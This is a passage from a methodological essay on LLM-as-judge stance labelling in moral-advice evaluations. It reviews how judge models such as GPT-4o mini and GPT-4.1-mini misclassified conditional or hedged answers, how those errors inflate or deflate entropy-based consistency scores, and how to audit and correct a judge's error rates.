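Elkins and Chun also tested whether a judge model could replace the annotators. They set a minimum macro-F1 of 0.70 before the test, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.351. The F1 for one class is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right and the share of the class's true members that the judge labels correctly. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over all classes, so a class with one member counts as much as a class with 110.

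| Class | Responses, by human label | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the action | 110 | 0.877 |
| Supports the action | 64 | 0.878 |
| Uncertain, or depends | 12 | 0 |
| Refuses, or invalid | 11 | 0 |
| Permissible but not required | 1 | 0 |

The scores of 0.877 and 0.878 add up to 1.755, which divided by five classes gives the average of 0.351, so the scores for the last three classes must be zero. The judge therefore got all 24 responses in those classes wrong. GPT-5 mini, a newer judge given the same prompt, used only the support and opposition labels.

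The low macro-F1 understates how well GPT-4o mini read clear stances. It classified 161 of the 198 responses correctly, an accuracy of 0.813. All 161 were among the 174 responses that clearly supported or opposed the action, so it was right on 93% of those. It also identified endorsements better than the program that read only the decision, whose F1 for that class was about 0.76.

A judge that must label every answer "for" or "against" can badly distort a consistency score. If all ten of a model's answers are "it depends", their true entropy is 0. The judge could easily split them five to five, which would give an entropy of 0.693 nats. If it labeled them all "for", the entropy would be correct, but the evaluator would report a stance that none of the answers expressed.

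These results may not carry over to ordinary advice. The required format put the decision first, then five numerical ratings, then a paragraph of reasoning. Deciding before explaining probably produces more contradictions and fewer abstentions than free-form advice would. Both judges were also small models. A stronger model, or a prompt with examples of conditional answers, might do much better.

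### A judge that found too few verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's judge made the opposite error, choosing "no verdict" too often. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-form replies to their Reddit dilemmas into five classes: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or no verdict. Two of the paper's tables, however, name Gemini as the judge. The prompt for the original posts defined each class and gave five worked examples. It reserved "no verdict" for replies that only summarised or gave advice, without moral judgment.

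An appendix compares the judge with the two human annotators on 59 different replies.

| Comparison, five classes | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 67.8% | 0.588 |
| Judge and first annotator | 47.5% | 0.356 |
| Judge and second annotator | 55.9% | 0.465 |

The main text gives a slightly lower kappa of 0.57 for the two annotators. They agreed only moderately despite using the same definitions, so the judge couldn't have matched both of them perfectly, but its average kappa of 0.41 is clearly lower than theirs.

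The judge did very well on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.79 to 0.90, compared with 0.76 between the annotators themselves. These figures may somewhat overstate the judge's performance, because the two-class comparison probably leaves out some of the 59 replies. The annotators' reported agreement of 88.7% isn't a possible share of 59, but it matches 47 out of 53. If the missing replies are the ones without a verdict, the comparison excludes the class that the judge had the most trouble with.

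The judge put 40% of the replies in the "no verdict" class, while the annotators put only 15 to 19% there. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the judge misclassified hedged advice as a refusal to give a verdict. A reply such as "I can see why you kept quiet, but a friend would probably want to know" is hedged but still takes a side.

A judge that labels too many replies "no verdict" can raise or lower the entropy. If a model gives the same hedged verdict in all ten replies and the judge labels three of them "no verdict", the entropy rises from 0 to 0.611 nats. But if five replies gently recommend telling the friend and five gently advise against it, a judge that labels all ten "no verdict" lowers the entropy from 0.693 nats to 0.

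The same error affects one of the paper's main findings, that only 35.7% of cases had the same verdict under all three protocols. These protocols appear to be a prompt that asks for the explanation before the verdict, one with the instructions in the system prompt, and the free-form condition. They can't all be forced-choice, because each model gave the same verdict under the three forced-choice protocols in 59 to 68% of cases.

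A free-form reply labeled "no verdict" almost always mismatches the forced-choice answer, because the forced-choice protocols rarely produce that label. On unedited posts, the judge gave it to 21.0% of free-form replies, while the two forced-choice protocols produced it in 0.2% and 2.0% of cases.

By a rough calculation, the judge's errors alone could account for the reported 35.7% of cases in which all three labels matched. The forced-choice protocols agreed with each other in 67.6% of cases. Suppose the free-form advice contained the same verdict in all of those cases, and the judge extracted it correctly only as often as it agreed with the annotators, 47.5 to 55.9% of the time. All three labels would then match in about 32 to 38% of cases.

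The judge's errors don't show that free-form and forced verdicts are the same. The 59 replies deliberately included many ambiguous ones, so the judge was probably more accurate on the full set. The annotators also found more replies without a verdict than the forced-choice protocols produced. Still, the true match rate is probably higher than 35.7%. The comparison among forced-choice prompts is safer evidence that the protocol affects verdicts, because it involved no judge and changing only the order or placement of the instructions altered many verdicts.

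One study's judge never used the abstention classes, and the other's used "no verdict" about twice as often as people did, so no standard correction would work for both. Evaluators have to measure the errors of their own judge and prompt on the kind of answers they are scoring.

### Near-perfect agreement on stated decisions

Some judge models do much better. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 20 moral dilemmas, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, mainly to study a bias in yes-or-no answers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off leaned so strongly towards "no" and towards the last option printed that its recorded stance depended almost entirely on whether the question asked if it approved or opposed.

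To avoid this bias, Huang also had models read the scenario and two possible courses of action, then state their decisions in their own words. A judge recorded which course the model chose, or that it did not clearly commit to either. Judges from two model families separately labelled the 23,035 responses in this part of the study, which came from 21 of the combinations.

- The two judges gave the same label 99.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985.
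- Both found a clear decision in 22,471 responses, and they never disagreed about which course it favoured.
- All 159 disagreements were about whether the response committed to a course at all.
- No recorded decision flipped when Huang changed the order of the judge's options, gave them neutral labels, or repeated the labelling.

Huang also read a set of hard cases without seeing the judges' labels. In this audit too, the direction of a decision was stable, but the boundary between committing and not committing was less stable.

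The labels also agreed fairly well with two measures that didn't use a judge. One came from numerical ratings of how acceptable each course of action was, and the other from forced choices, averaged over opposite versions of the question to cancel the yes–no bias. Across the dilemmas, the stance from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with each measure.

This is good evidence that a capable judge can identify a decision that a model has clearly stated, but weaker evidence that it can identify the stance in ordinary advice. Huang's models had to say which of two actions they would take, and 97.5% of their responses contained a decision that both judges recognised. The models in the Reddit study could sympathise and suggest a conversation without ever mentioning blame. Huang's labels were also simpler, with no class for conditional decisions.

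The correlation of 0.87 supports the stances but is weak evidence about the entropy. If a judge swapped 10% of its labels at random, the errors would multiply every average stance (on a scale from −1 to 1) by 0.8, given many responses per dilemma. Multiplying by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, but the errors would raise a perfectly consistent model's entropy from 0 to 0.325 nats. The agreement between the two judges rules out random errors of this size here.

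### Why agreeing judges can still be wrong

If two judges each swap 10% of the labels independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. To agree 99.3% of the time, each would need an independent error rate of only about 0.35%.

Errors that both judges make on the same answers don't lower their agreement. Suppose 30 of 100 answers say "tell her only if you are certain", and both judges label all of them "tell". If the judges also agree on the other 70 answers, and some of those get a different label, their kappa is 1 even though both are wrong about 30 answers. Swapping the order of the options or repeating the labelling wouldn't reveal these errors, because each judge would make them every time. Adding a third judge that makes the same errors would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong labels.

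Judges from different companies could share such a habit because they learned from similar text and similar training methods. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Framing the Narrative*. They tested ten models on ten political topics, wording each question in one side's vocabulary or the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". In a separate test, they changed the assumptions built into the question. The models answered in both multiple choice and free text, which gave 40 comparisons. The difference between the two sides' versions was statistically significant in all 40, and remained so in 38 after allowing for the small number of topics.

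Changing only the vocabulary reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Models from different developers shifted in the same direction, towards the side the wording suggested.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the positions that models expressed on political topics, not the labels models gave to other texts, but a judge might be open to the same influence. Suppose an answer calls the affair a "betrayal", as someone in favor of telling might, but advises the user to stay out of it. If several judges gave too much weight to the wording, they would all label the answer "tell". An evaluator could test for this by rewriting some answers in more loaded or more neutral language, without changing the advice, and checking whether the labels change.

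### Checking a judge before using its labels

Stance labels should include a class for conditional advice, such as "tell her once you are certain", separate from the class for answers that give no advice, such as "only you can decide", because conditional advice still gives the user a rule to follow. The judge also needs a definition of a condition. Advice on how to tell her, such as "in person", would normally not count, but advice on whether to tell her would.

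Adding a class for conditional answers to the judge's prompt isn't enough, since GPT-4o mini had one for uncertain and conditional answers and never used it correctly. The evaluator should also test the judge on a fair number of answers that people have already labelled as conditional and count how many it finds. With only 12 responses, as in Elkins and Chun's uncertain class, a judge that missed all of them could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

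People should also label a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should include several answers to the same question, to show whether the judge's errors are scattered or all go the same way, and it should cover every model in the comparison, because error rates can differ a great deal between models. In the study by Elkins and Chun, the kappa between the program's endorsement labels and the human ones was 0.90 for the Chinese models, 0.74 for the American commercial models and only 0.25 for the small open ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden. With two or more annotators, the evaluator can see which disagreements come from the judge and which come from unclear categories.

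The evaluator can use the human labels to work out how much entropy the judge's errors would produce alone. With ten answers and a random error rate of 10%, a perfectly consistent model would get an average entropy of 0.267 nats. This is lower than 0.325 because the judge makes no errors in 35% of such sets. If a real model averages 0.30 over many questions, most of its apparent inconsistency could be labelling error.

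The judge's error rate is uncertain. If people find 10 errors in a sample of 100 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. For a perfectly consistent model with many answers per question, these errors alone would produce an entropy between 0.21 and 0.46 nats. Reporting the score at both ends of the interval would show whether the judge's errors could explain a difference between two models.

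It is also possible to correct the shares before computing the entropy. With two stances and the same error rate e in both directions, solving the earlier equation for the true share gives

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

If 90% of the labels are "tell her" and the error rate is 10%, the corrected share is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 and the entropy is 0. The formula can give impossible results for a single set of ten answers. Ten identical labels produce a share of 1.125, which the evaluator would have to reduce to 1. The formula therefore works better on large samples. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels again would add a second round of errors instead of correcting the first, and would raise the entropy from 0.325 to 0.471 nats.

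With more than two stances, the evaluator needs a table of how often the judge gives each label to each true stance. Suppose the true shares are 0.5 for "tell", 0.3 for conditional answers and 0.2 for a third stance, and the judge's only error is to label 40% of the conditional answers as "tell". The measured shares are then 0.62, 0.18 and 0.20, and the entropy is 0.927 nats instead of 1.030. Because the judge labels 60% of conditional answers correctly, dividing 0.18 by 0.6 recovers their true share of 0.3, and subtracting the mislabeled 0.12 from 0.62 recovers the "tell" share of 0.5. But if the judge labels every conditional answer as "tell", no calculation on its labels can recover the conditional share, and someone has to label the answers again.
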